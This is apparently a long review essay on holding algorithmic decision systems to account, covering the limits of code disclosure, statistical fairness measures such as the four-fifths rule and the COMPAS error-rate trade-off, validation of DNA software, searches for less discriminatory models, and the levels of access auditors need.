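# Accountability for algorithmic systems beyond transparency: continuing tests, audits and court-appointed technical experts

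## Why disclosure alone does not show whether a system works

Algorithmic accountability is the effort to make organisations answer for decisions that their software makes or shapes, such as which loan applications a bank approves, which taxpayers a revenue office examines, who gets a visa and whose benefits stop. An algorithmic system includes the program, the data it uses, and the people and rules around it. Disclosure is a poor test of whether a system works, and a poorer one of whether it still works after the next update. Many legal scholars have nevertheless asked for disclosure above all for decades, because they expect outsiders who can see the code, the data or the reasoning to find what is wrong with them. Other procedures are meant to make up for the limits of disclosure, including repeated testing, independent audits and technical experts whom courts appoint to examine a system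 and report on it.

Heartbleed was a security flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption program on which much of the internet relied. Anyone could read the code, yet *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the error, though of a common kind, got through the open-source vetting process and went unnoticed for two years. Even the best commercial tools for catching this class of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they searched for. OpenSSL makes no decisions about people, so the case is only an analogy, but it ought to favour disclosure, since the code was complete and public, skilled readers had good reason to look, and the mistake was small. A benefits agency that publishes its eligibility software can expect fewer and less expert readers.

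### Terms

Transparency means disclosing a system's existence, code, data, logic or results to people outside the organisation that runs it. An audit is an independent check of a named system against stated expectations, intended to hold someone to account. The organisation itself carries out a first-party audit, which is independent only to a degree. A contractor it hires carries out a second-party audit, and an outsider with no contract carries out a third-party audit. Persistent testing is testing repeated, on a schedule or continuously, for as long as a system is in use. A special master is someone a judge appoints to do specialised work in a case, such as examining evidence or supervising compliance.

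The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, so a law that requires one may be calling for either a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data. Kroll and colleagues quote an engineering standard that defines an audit broadly, as an independent evaluation of whether software conforms to the rules and specifications that apply to it, but they mainly discuss audits as tests from outside, in which the auditor observes the system's inputs and outputs. Their doubts about auditing are largely about that narrower practice.

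### Reading the code and running it

People who demand published code assume that a competent reader can work out from it how the program will behave, and this is partly true. Static analysis, the examination of code without running it, shows what kind of data a program takes in, what kind of output it can produce and where it branches. A reader who finds a line that treats incomes below a threshold differently from incomes above it knows which inputs to try next. If the programmers wrote the code with analysis in mind, a reader can sometimes also prove an invariant, a fact about the program that holds whatever data it receives. The aviation industry uses such proofs to make sure that guidance software does not crash.

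Most code is hard to assess just by reading it, because it may be long or deliberately obscure and its meaning depends on things outside the text. The same line can do different things depending on which version of a library (a stock of shared code) it calls. Programs that draw statistical samples often use the time of day as the starting point for their random numbers, so a run at noon and a run at one o'clock pick different people. Programmers who want to hide something in their code often can. The Underhanded C Contest is a competition to write code that passes visual inspection but misbehaves, for example by miscounting votes. Kroll and colleagues also cite a back door in Juniper's network security products that went undetected for years despite expert review.

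Dynamic testing, which means running the program and looking at the results, avoids some of these obstacles because the libraries and the clock are part of the test. But there are often too many possible inputs to test them all. A system that considers forty yes-or-no facts about each applicant has about 1.1 trillion possible applicants, and testing a thousand of them every second would take about 35 years. Real systems often consider more than forty facts, many of them with more than two possible values. Testers therefore use a sample, which gives no certainty about any case outside it, even one that differs only slightly from a tested case. A few thousand properly drawn cases give a good estimate of how often a system errs, which is enough for some purposes, but they cannot rule out a rare and serious failure or a back door triggered by a single input.

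How much a tester can learn also depends on access. A tester with black-box access, who can only submit inputs and see outputs, may find that a system treats two nearly identical applicants differently but not know why. A programmer may have written a special rule for one of them, they may fall on either side of a sensible boundary, or the system may overreact to small changes. White-box access, the ability to inspect the code, model parameters and internal workings, lets the tester choose better cases and combine inspection with testing. If the tester can establish from the code that the program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test is enough for that class.

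Kroll and colleagues rank black-box evaluation as the least powerful method available. The ranking is fair for finding causes, but one of their own examples suggests that it understates the method's value for finding harm. In a study of car dealerships by the law professor Ian Ayres, testers all followed the same bargaining strategy, and dealers gave women and members of minorities worse prices than white men. A buyer could watch every step of the bargaining without learning this, because the pattern only showed when buyers were compared.

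### Why no general checker exists

No tool can take any program and any property and always determine correctly whether the program has that property. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. This is called the halting problem. If a program that could do this (a "decider") existed, one could write a second program that takes the text of any program and uses the decider to find out whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. The second program then does the opposite: it runs for ever if the decider's answer is "finishes", and stops if the answer is "never finishes". When the second program is given its own text, the decider's answer is therefore wrong whether the program stops or runs for ever, so no such decider can exist.

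H. G. Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, meaning any that some programs have and others lack. For example, for any program P and input x, one can write a lending program that runs P on x, discards the outcome, and then refuses every woman who applies. The lending program refuses women if P finishes, but if P never finishes, it never reaches the applications and refuses nobody. A tool that could always determine whether a lending program refuses women would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

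The theorems concern all possible programs, and many individual programs, such as a credit formula with twelve weights and a cut-off, are easy to analyse. Kroll and colleagues say that testing can establish particular properties for restricted classes of programs, especially programs designed to be tested. In practice, the theorems mean that no regulator can buy a tool that will certify every program vendors submit, so evidence about a system has to come from work on that system.

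### When the rule is not in the code

Unlike the systems discussed so far, a machine learning system gets its decision rule from past examples. Programmers write the procedure that looks for patterns in those examples. Two employers could run identical code and end up with very different rules if one used the records of fair recruiters and the other used the records of prejudiced ones. Someone who read only the code would not see the difference.

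Kroll and colleagues use the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme as an example. From 2004 to 2012, 83 per cent of stops were of black or Hispanic people, who made up 52 per cent of residents, while 10 per cent were of white people, who made up 33 per cent. A system that learned from those records whom to stop could reproduce the imbalance even if its code never mentioned race. Such a pattern can also develop after a system is launched. Google's advertising system showed advertisements for arrest records much more often on searches for names that suggested a black person, probably because users clicked on those advertisements more often and the system learned from the clicks.

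An organisation could also publish the learned model and its training data. This would tell a reader more, but sometimes no one can explain how the model reaches its results, and the information soon goes out of date. Engineers keep revising spam filters and search rankings in response to people who try to outwit them. Some systems update their rules after every decision, so any rule the organisation publishes is no longer in use.

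There are good reasons for secrecy too. If a tax office publishes the signs of evasion it looks for, evaders will remove them. Credit files contain private information that the law may forbid a lender to reveal. And when a system uses chance, even full disclosure may not show whether a result is valid. The United States, for example, awards some visas by lottery. If an official ran a fully disclosed lottery program repeatedly until a favoured applicant won, the final result would still look valid.

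As a remedy, Kroll and colleagues propose building the evidence into the system in advance. Before it knows who will apply, an agency publishes a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed digital envelope containing its decision rule. Afterwards it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the sealed rule produced a given decision, without revealing the rule. This establishes what they call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone. They acknowledge that procedural regularity does not make the rule a good one, and that the method does not work for a system whose designers made no provision for it.

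Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, addresses the first of those limits. An employer's model may rate women poorly because the employer measured physical strength where dexterity mattered more, or because biased supervisors wrote the evaluations from which the model learned. These causes lie outside the software, so a proof about the software cannot reveal them, and someone has to examine the resulting decisions. Kroll and colleagues had also suggested that American law might prevent an organisation from correcting a model once an audit had found bias in it. Kim reads the case they relied on, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), more narrowly, as concerning an employer's adverse action against identifiable people on grounds of race and leaving employers free to revise a model for future use. Kim seems right that the decisions themselves need examining, because a proof that a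 bank applied the same rule to everyone, though useful, does not show how many sound borrowers the rule turned away.

### Who reads the disclosure, and what they can do about it

Even when disclosure is complete and the rule is legible, someone must still read it, understand it and be in a position to act. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, list ten limits of the transparency ideal, several of which concern the difficulty of turning what people see into change. Exposure works by shaming people who are open to shame, and the trade in personal data has so far continued despite it. An organisation can comply with a demand for records by printing them on hundreds of reams of paper and leaving the reader to search. The ideal also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and judge its importance, usually with no one to discuss it with. *Transparent to whom?*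 similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. These arguments from history and example identify what disclosure needs in order to succeed, but they do not establish how often it fails.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how programmers of American welfare systems routinely changed the substance of benefit rules when translating them into code, and so made new policy that neither the public nor the courts could review. The automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. A claimant who obtained a hearing might face an officer who presumed that the computer was right. Expert testimony could have countered that presumption, but courts applying the usual legal balancing of costs and benefits would probably have found it too expensive to require.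 *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which Citron co-wrote, adds that the wrong rules got into the software mostly through mistake or inattention, and that the missing audit trails made the decisions hard to challenge.

Citron proposed replacing part of the contest between claimant and agency with "a carefully structured inquisitorial model of quality control". In an inquisitorial procedure, officials investigate for themselves instead of waiting for the parties to bring them evidence. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) applied the idea to credit scores and similar ratings, and argued that regulators should be able to test such systems for fairness and accuracy. Both proposals make someone other than the person hurt by the decision responsible for checking the system. Audit trails also need protection, because logs are ordinary files that anyone with the right access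 can rewrite.

### The case for disclosure

Disclosure is still necessary. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2019, Katyal (2026) accepts most of the criticism, agreeing that code for a learning system is too complex to interpret by reading alone, that some decisions must stay opaque to prevent gaming, and that audits have limits too. But Katyal argues that accountability is "impossible without some forms of transparency", and companies use trade secrecy to withhold even those. In 2005 the voting-machine maker Diebold refused to obey a North Carolina law that required manufacturers to deposit their source code with an agent approved by the state's board of elections. After a series of court battles, it left the state. The law required only that the code be available to an examiner, not that it be published, and an expert examination cannot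 begin without that access.

The two positions are compatible. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is not sufficient and that full disclosure of source code is not always necessary. Katyal argues that some disclosure is necessary, and quotes with approval another scholar's call for transparency of inputs and outputs. The cryptographic scheme supports Katyal's view, since the agency has to publish its commitment and the test that its secret rule is supposed to pass. Kim goes further and classes auditing as a method of transparency, because an audit reveals how a system behaves.

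There is still disagreement over who should examine these systems. Kroll and colleagues accept that a court or an oversight body may examine what the public may not see. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* objects that this form of accountability leaves a great deal to developers' discretion and excludes the public. It argues that people need to know which systems their government uses, and to what effect, because they are entitled to a say in whether it should use them. The objection is sound, but it concerns whether a system should be used, not whether it works. Citizens need disclosure to decide whether the police should have a prediction tool, and an expert's certificate cannot replace it, but finding out whether the tool predicts anything requires testing.

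### What persistent oversight adds

Repeated testing is the most obvious addition. Programmers commonly rerun their test cases whenever they change a program, in case a fix has broken something else. Outside checks of decision systems also need to be repeated, because a system's performance may drift after it passes, as the data, the users or the system itself changes. Statistical monitoring is the usual way to detect this drift. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, shows the danger of relying on a single approval. It went into use on the strength of its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software bug then let it give unsafe doses. There were six accidents and three deaths, and investigators found that overconfident engineers and operators had failed to recognise the problem even after several of the accidents.

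Persistent oversight also gives people access to expertise they lack. A benefits claimant cannot run a test suite, and a judge seldom can either. A special master or other court-appointed expert can run the tests for them. The expert can also examine trade secrets and private records under a confidentiality order, which greatly weakens the usual arguments against opening a system to inspection.

Experts can achieve little if the operator can decline to answer their questions. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines accountability as a relation to a forum, such as a regulator, court or manager, that can request information about what an agent did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Publication alone supplies only the information the publisher chose to release. A forum with authority can also ask follow-up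 questions, insist on a test that the operator would rather not run, and penalize refusal. Kun sees the sanction as a means of getting the operator to change the system.

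## Choosing what to test and what counts as failure

A regulator or court that can compel answers still has to decide what to ask. Before testing begins, an auditor needs to specify the system and version, the people it affects, the harm they might suffer, how to measure that harm, the level at which it becomes unacceptable, and what happens if the system exceeds that level. For a hiring program, the plan might cover version 3.1, with the settings one employer used from January to June, and everyone who applied to that employer for warehouse work in that period. The harm might be that women miss interviews for reasons unrelated to the job, and the measure might be the share of women the program recommends, compared with the share of men. The employer might agree in advance to suspend the program if the women's share falls below a set fraction of the men's. People can reasonably dispute every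 item in such a plan, but they should do so before the results arrive, because an auditor who chooses the measure afterwards can often find one that the system passes.

Software makes it easier, in one respect, to identify the practice being challenged. American discrimination law requires plaintiffs to identify the particular practice that causes a disparity, and in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court found no common practice in the separate discretionary choices of thousands of managers. Yunsieg Kim and Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a program is such a practice because an investigator can rerun it on altered inputs, which nobody can do with a manager. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court described an AI screening system as a "unified policy" and provisionally let applicants pursue their claims together. The argument holds for a fixed program,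 but an algorithmic system also includes people and changes over time, so an auditor who looks only at the program may test the wrong thing.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio, a common measure for decisions that select some people and reject others, is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a program recommends 40 of 200 women and 60 of 200 men, the rates are 20 and 30 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.30, or 0.67.

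The best-known threshold for this ratio is 0.8, and the hiring program, at 0.67, falls below it. The threshold comes from guidelines on employee selection that four American agencies adopted in 1978, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work. Under this four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, and generally do not if it is higher (EEOC, 2024).

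Now suppose that it recommends 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men. The ratio is again 0.67, but it proves almost nothing. If the employer had drawn ten of the 40 names at random, the split would have been at least as uneven as six to four about 72 times in 100. Recommending one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83, which is a pass. With 200 people in each group, a random draw of 100 names would produce a gap at least as wide as 60 to 40 only about 3 times in 100, and it would take eight more women to reach 0.8.

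A threshold should therefore come with a sample size and preferably a confidence interval, the range of underlying values reasonably compatible with the data. At the usual 95 per cent level, the interval runs from about 0.22 to 2.0 for the groups of twenty and from about 0.47 to 0.94 for the groups of 200. So even the larger sample does not establish that the underlying ratio is below 0.8, though it is good evidence that women fared worse.

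*An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculates how often the rule errs, and concludes that it misses many real cases of discrimination and flags fair procedures a substantial fraction of the time. A simple calculation supports this. If women and men each have a 25 per cent chance of selection and twenty of each apply, one sex's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 65 per cent of the time. With 200 of each, it will do so about one time in five. If the true chances are 20 and 30 per cent and each group has twenty applicants, the group with the lower chance will still reach four-fifths of the other's rate nearly four times in ten.

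The guidelines allow for much of this. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a benefits program approves 96 per cent of claims from one group and 99 per cent from another, the impact ratio is 0.97, which passes easily, but the program refuses the first group's claims four times as often. The ratio leaves out people who never applied, although under the guidelines a smaller difference may matter if the employer's conduct discouraged a group from applying.

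In the United States the rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concludes in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasons that they envisage liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions based on race. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gave November 2026 as the projected date for the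 EEOC's final action. Kim and Eisler point out that a later administration can overrule such an opinion. Whatever happens to the guidelines, a properly measured low ratio still calls for an explanation, but American employers now have less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring one.

### COMPAS: two measures and two verdicts

The impact ratio takes no account of whether the decisions were right. An auditor can compare error rates instead, but there is more than one kind. American criminal justice agencies use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that COMPAS discriminated against black defendants because its false positive rates differed by race: black defendants who did not reoffend were more often wrongly rated as high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the program was calibrated across groups,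 meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend whatever their race. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe a fairness-checking tool that supported both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. They conclude that audits of the same data can reach conflicting verdicts when nobody has specified the fairness criterion.

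Both sides could be right because arithmetic ties the measures together. This is easiest to see with a simplified tool that either flags a person as high risk or does not. Four quantities describe how it performs in any one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who reoffend whom the tool failed to flag.
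- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool flagged.

In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

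Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups, so that its flags are equally trustworthy in both and it misses the same share of reoffenders. In the first group the base rate is 50 per cent, so 500 of every 1,000 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 30 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 30 per cent, so 300 of every 1,000 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700, or about 13 per cent. People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second, even though the two groups' flags are treated the same way.

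When base rates differ between groups, a tool that wrongly flags anyone cannot have the same false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) for every group. The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 13 per cent and keep its PPV at 0.7, but the tool would then miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. Better prediction would reduce this conflict, but would remove it only if the tool stopped flagging people wrongly.

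The choice of measure depends on the harm the audit addresses. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, since a wrong flag may lead to detention, while a judge has good reason to want a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant. An audit can report both measures, but if only one is to carry a consequence, someone has to choose it and justify the choice.

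Both measures also inherit any bias in police records, as a system trained on New York's stop-and-frisk data would. If the records count arrests as reoffending, part of the difference in base rates may come from policing. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that an evaluation treats the recorded outcome as the truth, so a model gets credit for correctly predicting a wrong record.

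### Meeting a standard without answering the question

A written standard should make some of these choices for auditors, or at least require auditors to make them openly, but one standard for DNA software did neither. Probabilistic genotyping software helps a crime laboratory decide whether a suspect's DNA is present in a sample, such as a swab from a shoe, that may contain DNA from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if the suspect had not. The analyst has to enter an estimate of the number of contributors, and a wrong estimate can change the result considerably. American laboratories must test the software themselves before using it in criminal cases. In two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the limits that the laboratory's tests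 had established.

Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied ASB 018, a standard for these tests that the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020. They extracted every relevant requirement containing the word "shall" and compared the requirements with five public reports, totalling more than 280 pages, on successive versions of STRmix, a program that 91 American laboratories use. New York City's laboratory had produced two of the reports, and laboratories in Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County one each. Where the wording was ambiguous, the researchers chose the most permissive reading to find out what the standard would allow. On that reading all five reports complied, although three were older than the standard and only Maryland's claimed compliance. But the reports fell short of the aims the researchers identified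 in the standard and its factsheet at every stage, from the scope of the tests to the publication of the results.

The first problem was the standard's definition of the system as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst. When the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories measured how well STRmix distinguished contributors from non-contributors, they gave it the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate. This can hide errors. In New York's later report, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and the program then missed some genuine contributors. Palm Beach also counted its earlier tests of version 2.4 as part of the evidence for the precision of version 2.6.2, the version it was validating.

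The laboratories often chose convenient samples. The standard provides for accuracy tests on single-person samples and simple two-person mixtures, but all five laboratories tested accuracy only on single-person samples, which are among the least likely to cause problems. Three of the reports describe no mixtures made specifically from relatives, though such mixtures are common in real cases and the similarity of relatives' DNA makes false matches more likely. Maryland used one four-person sample to test whether repeated runs gave consistent results, and New York's later study used eight samples of various sizes. None of the reports explains why its number of samples was sufficient.

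The laboratories also did not say beforehand what would count as failure. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not said what it expected. New York's earlier report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". No laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any type of sample. Some decided to report likelihood ratios in a middle range as inconclusive, but a false result with an extreme ratio can still reach a jury.

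Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors. A laboratory can meet the second requirement by noting whether a wrong estimate raises or lowers the likelihood ratio, without measuring how often it makes the answer wrong. The standard also requires samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework, but does not require the laboratory to specify that casework. New York City's hiring-audit law has a similar weakness, because it gives companies considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their software.

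The five reports are a small sample of the hundred or so that probably exist, and all came from a voluntary repository and concerned one program. Two of the researchers frequently testify as experts in cases involving such software, and the permissive reading was bound to make the gaps look as wide as possible. The study shows that a laboratory can satisfy the standard with a weak audit, but not how many do or whether STRmix misled a jury in any particular case. However, at least one court has already counted compliance with the relevant standards, including this board's, in favour of admitting the software's results, so the weak drafting matters in practice to defendants.

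### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The tests described so far compare a system with a fixed expectation. An auditor can also compare it with other systems the developer could have built. Black and colleagues argue that this is worth doing because a prediction problem rarely has one best solution. Two models may each be right about 90 per cent of applicants but wrong about different people, so one may reject far more members of a minority than the other. They define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that meaningfully reduces the disparity in selection rates while performing as well as the original, or with a difference too small to matter in practice. They say that such an alternative almost always exists when a model has a disparate impact, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look.

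Looking for a less discriminatory model means revisiting design choices, such as the data, input features, training settings and outcome to predict, and testing each candidate model for disparity as well as accuracy. In one experiment with a criminal risk tool, researchers found models within 1 per cent of the original's accuracy that cut the racial disparity in selection rates by more than 10 per cent. The American tax authority reduced disparate impact without collecting new data, by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether fraud had occurred.

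In December 2020, after civil rights groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed to let an outside monitor, the law firm Relman Colfax, examine its lending model, which used information about borrowers' education. The monitor found that the model approved black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white ones, and searched for alternatives by trying different subsets of the input features and adjusting the training settings. Because Upstart's own performance measure varied from one test to another, the monitor treated any model within the range of that uncertainty as equally good. One alternative reduced the gaps for black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the narrower of two ranges, 10 points either side of the original model's average. Another reduced them further but stayed only within the wider range of 20 points. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would unacceptably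 compromise accuracy, and declined to adopt it. By the time the monitor reported, nearly two years after the agreement, Upstart had replaced the model.

Two of the article's co-authors advised one of the civil rights groups in that process, and their account understandably favours the search. It does show that alternatives exist in a working business, but it is less clear that they were equally good. A result inside the range of uncertainty means that the test could not tell two models apart, which is weaker evidence than showing that they perform alike. Under this method, a company that measured its model imprecisely would have to accept more alternatives. An equal danger is that a company could insist on almost identical performance and so rarely have to change anything. The monitor warned that testing would then become "window-dressing". Black and colleagues would make the company justify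 the margin it chooses. Parties can avoid some of this dispute by agreeing on numbers early, as Meta did with its variance targets for advertising.

There are other technical objections, most of which Black and colleagues accept. Lenders care about which mistakes a model makes, since a bad loan may cost more than a lost customer, and adding a requirement about types of error leaves fewer alternative models to choose from. A model that narrows the gap for black applicants may widen it for Hispanic applicants or for women. If someone tries thousands of models and picks the one with the smallest disparity, that result may be due to chance, so the final comparison should use data kept out of the search. A search also cannot fix a model whose data are the product of discrimination. Black and colleagues give the example of tenant screening, which relies on criminal, eviction and credit records,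 and say that landlords should abandon such systems if nobody can rebuild them on a sounder basis.

The EEOC's guidelines expect an employer that has to validate a selection procedure to investigate alternatives, and to use the one with less adverse impact when two are substantially equally valid. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion would instead require the plaintiff to prove that an alternative is equally effective and has less disparate impact, and would resolve reasonable disputes about its cost or effectiveness in the employer's favour. The opinion concerns employment, but under the same approach Upstart would presumably have won, since the parties disputed effectiveness. The opinion also treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which could cover a developer who prefers a model because its racial gap is smaller. Black and colleagues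 think that using demographic data only to compare finished models, and not to train them, should avoid this problem. Their position is plausible, but the opinion makes it riskier for an employer to rely on.

Kim and Eisler argue that software should make it easier to prove that a better alternative exists, because anyone who has the model can run a modified version on the same applicants and compare the results. But few plaintiffs have the model, the applicants' records, or the money to search for alternatives, which took Upstart's monitor nearly two years even with the company's cooperation.

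## Getting enough access to test

Outside researchers rarely get the cooperation that Upstart's monitor had. They can usually see only what a deployed system shows its users, and Vadlamani and colleagues find that AI companies are becoming more restrictive as they compete. An auditor therefore has to work out how much access is needed to test a particular claim, because each further level exposes more of the operator's secrets or other people's private data.

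### Testing from outside

Some faults are visible in a system's output. In the 1970s, American travel agents booked flights through SABRE, a reservation system owned by American Airlines. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight on the screen was often one of American's, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that it had built the system to gain this advantage, and in 1984 regulators ordered the operators of such systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked.

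Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, start from this case. They argue that bias on online platforms is usually harder to spot, because each user sees different results and nobody sees the pattern. Their remedy adapts the field experiments that American housing officials developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination, and they distinguish five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and examine it.
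- In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what the platform showed them, or collect the users' searches and results with their consent.
- In a scraping audit, a program sends the platform repeated requests and records the replies.
- In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users, so that researchers can vary one trait at a time.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers take the place of those programs.

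Scraping works well for testing claims about what a platform shows publicly. A journalist used it to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix. Scraping cannot easily show why two people get different results, because the researcher has not randomly assigned anyone to a group. User audits have the same weakness, and they need enough people from every group that the platform might treat differently. People also misreport what they did online, and few will share their searches about illness or debt.

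Sock puppets come closest to an experiment. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, 2020) used them to build browsing profiles that signalled a particular race or gender. But sock puppets feed false data into the system, and the researcher has to hope that the platform cannot tell them from real users. Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, partly for a legal reason. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes unauthorised access to a computer, and website owners could define authorisation in their terms of service. One of them had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal, yet nothing seemed to forbid paying a person to do by hand what the program did. Courts had accepted the older audit studies, as Urman (2024) notes, although those wasted far more of innocent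 people's time.

The criminal risk has since shrunk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case that Sandvig and other researchers brought, a federal court held that breaking a public website's terms of service for research does not violate the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A platform can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn won a breach of contract claim in 2022 against hiQ, a company that had scraped its users' profiles, even though an appeals court had doubted that the Act covered public pages.

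Outside testing works best on systems that anyone can use, such as a housing site where a researcher can open ten accounts. Testing a tax system the same way would mean filing invented returns, which is illegal.

### Queries, records and documents

An auditor can query a system directly with the operator's permission. Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that this black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs. With it, the auditor can test the system itself instead of a description of it, whatever kind of model it uses, and can do so before it harms anyone. To test a hiring program, for example, the auditor could submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's.

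Queries do not show who actually applied, or how well the people the program recommended did the job. They also carry some risk for the operator. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite work in which outsiders used queries alone to infer a model's design, recover its training data or train a cheaper copy.

Decision logs fill part of the gap by recording what real people submitted and what the system decided. If the operator adds what happened afterwards, an auditor can calculate impact ratios and error rates for the people affected. Even then, a bank's records cannot show whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Logs are also the most intrusive material for the people in them, since a useful file may combine names, incomes, health and race.

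The logs of newer AI systems may include the standing instructions given to the model and a record of each action it took. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes access to such logs as grey-box, the level a company normally has when it deploys someone else's model. Other writers use "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. An access agreement should list the items it covers, because two parties could agree to "grey-box access" and expect different things.

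The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data that platforms do not publish. Its access rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Under Article 40, researchers must show a national regulator that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding and can keep the data secure. If they qualify, the regulator can require the platform to supply data for research on systemic risks in the Union. The platform may object that it lacks the data, or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the request. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025.

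A separate provision of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. The Act does not give researchers access to a bank's credit model or a welfare agency's eligibility program.

Training data and internal documents can explain faults that an auditor finds by querying a system. If a company's records show that an unrepresentative group labelled its training examples, the auditor knows which biases to test for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results let an auditor concentrate on what the developer did not test. But auditors can use these records only if developers keep them. In *Can AI be Auditable?*,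 Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming, and that poor logging adds to the problem. Disclosure also carries risks, because training data may contain personal or copyrighted material and the documents may reveal the choices that competitors would most like to copy.

### Whether auditors need to see inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that querying a system can prove it has a fault but can seldom give much assurance that it has none. White-box access, which lets auditors examine the system's internals, makes the search for faults more efficient. In a neural network, an auditor can compute the gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would change the output, and use it to find inputs that cause failures. An auditor limited to queries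 has to estimate the gradient from many trials. An auditor with full access can also fine-tune the model, training it briefly on new examples, to find out whether it still has a harmful ability that the developer suppressed.

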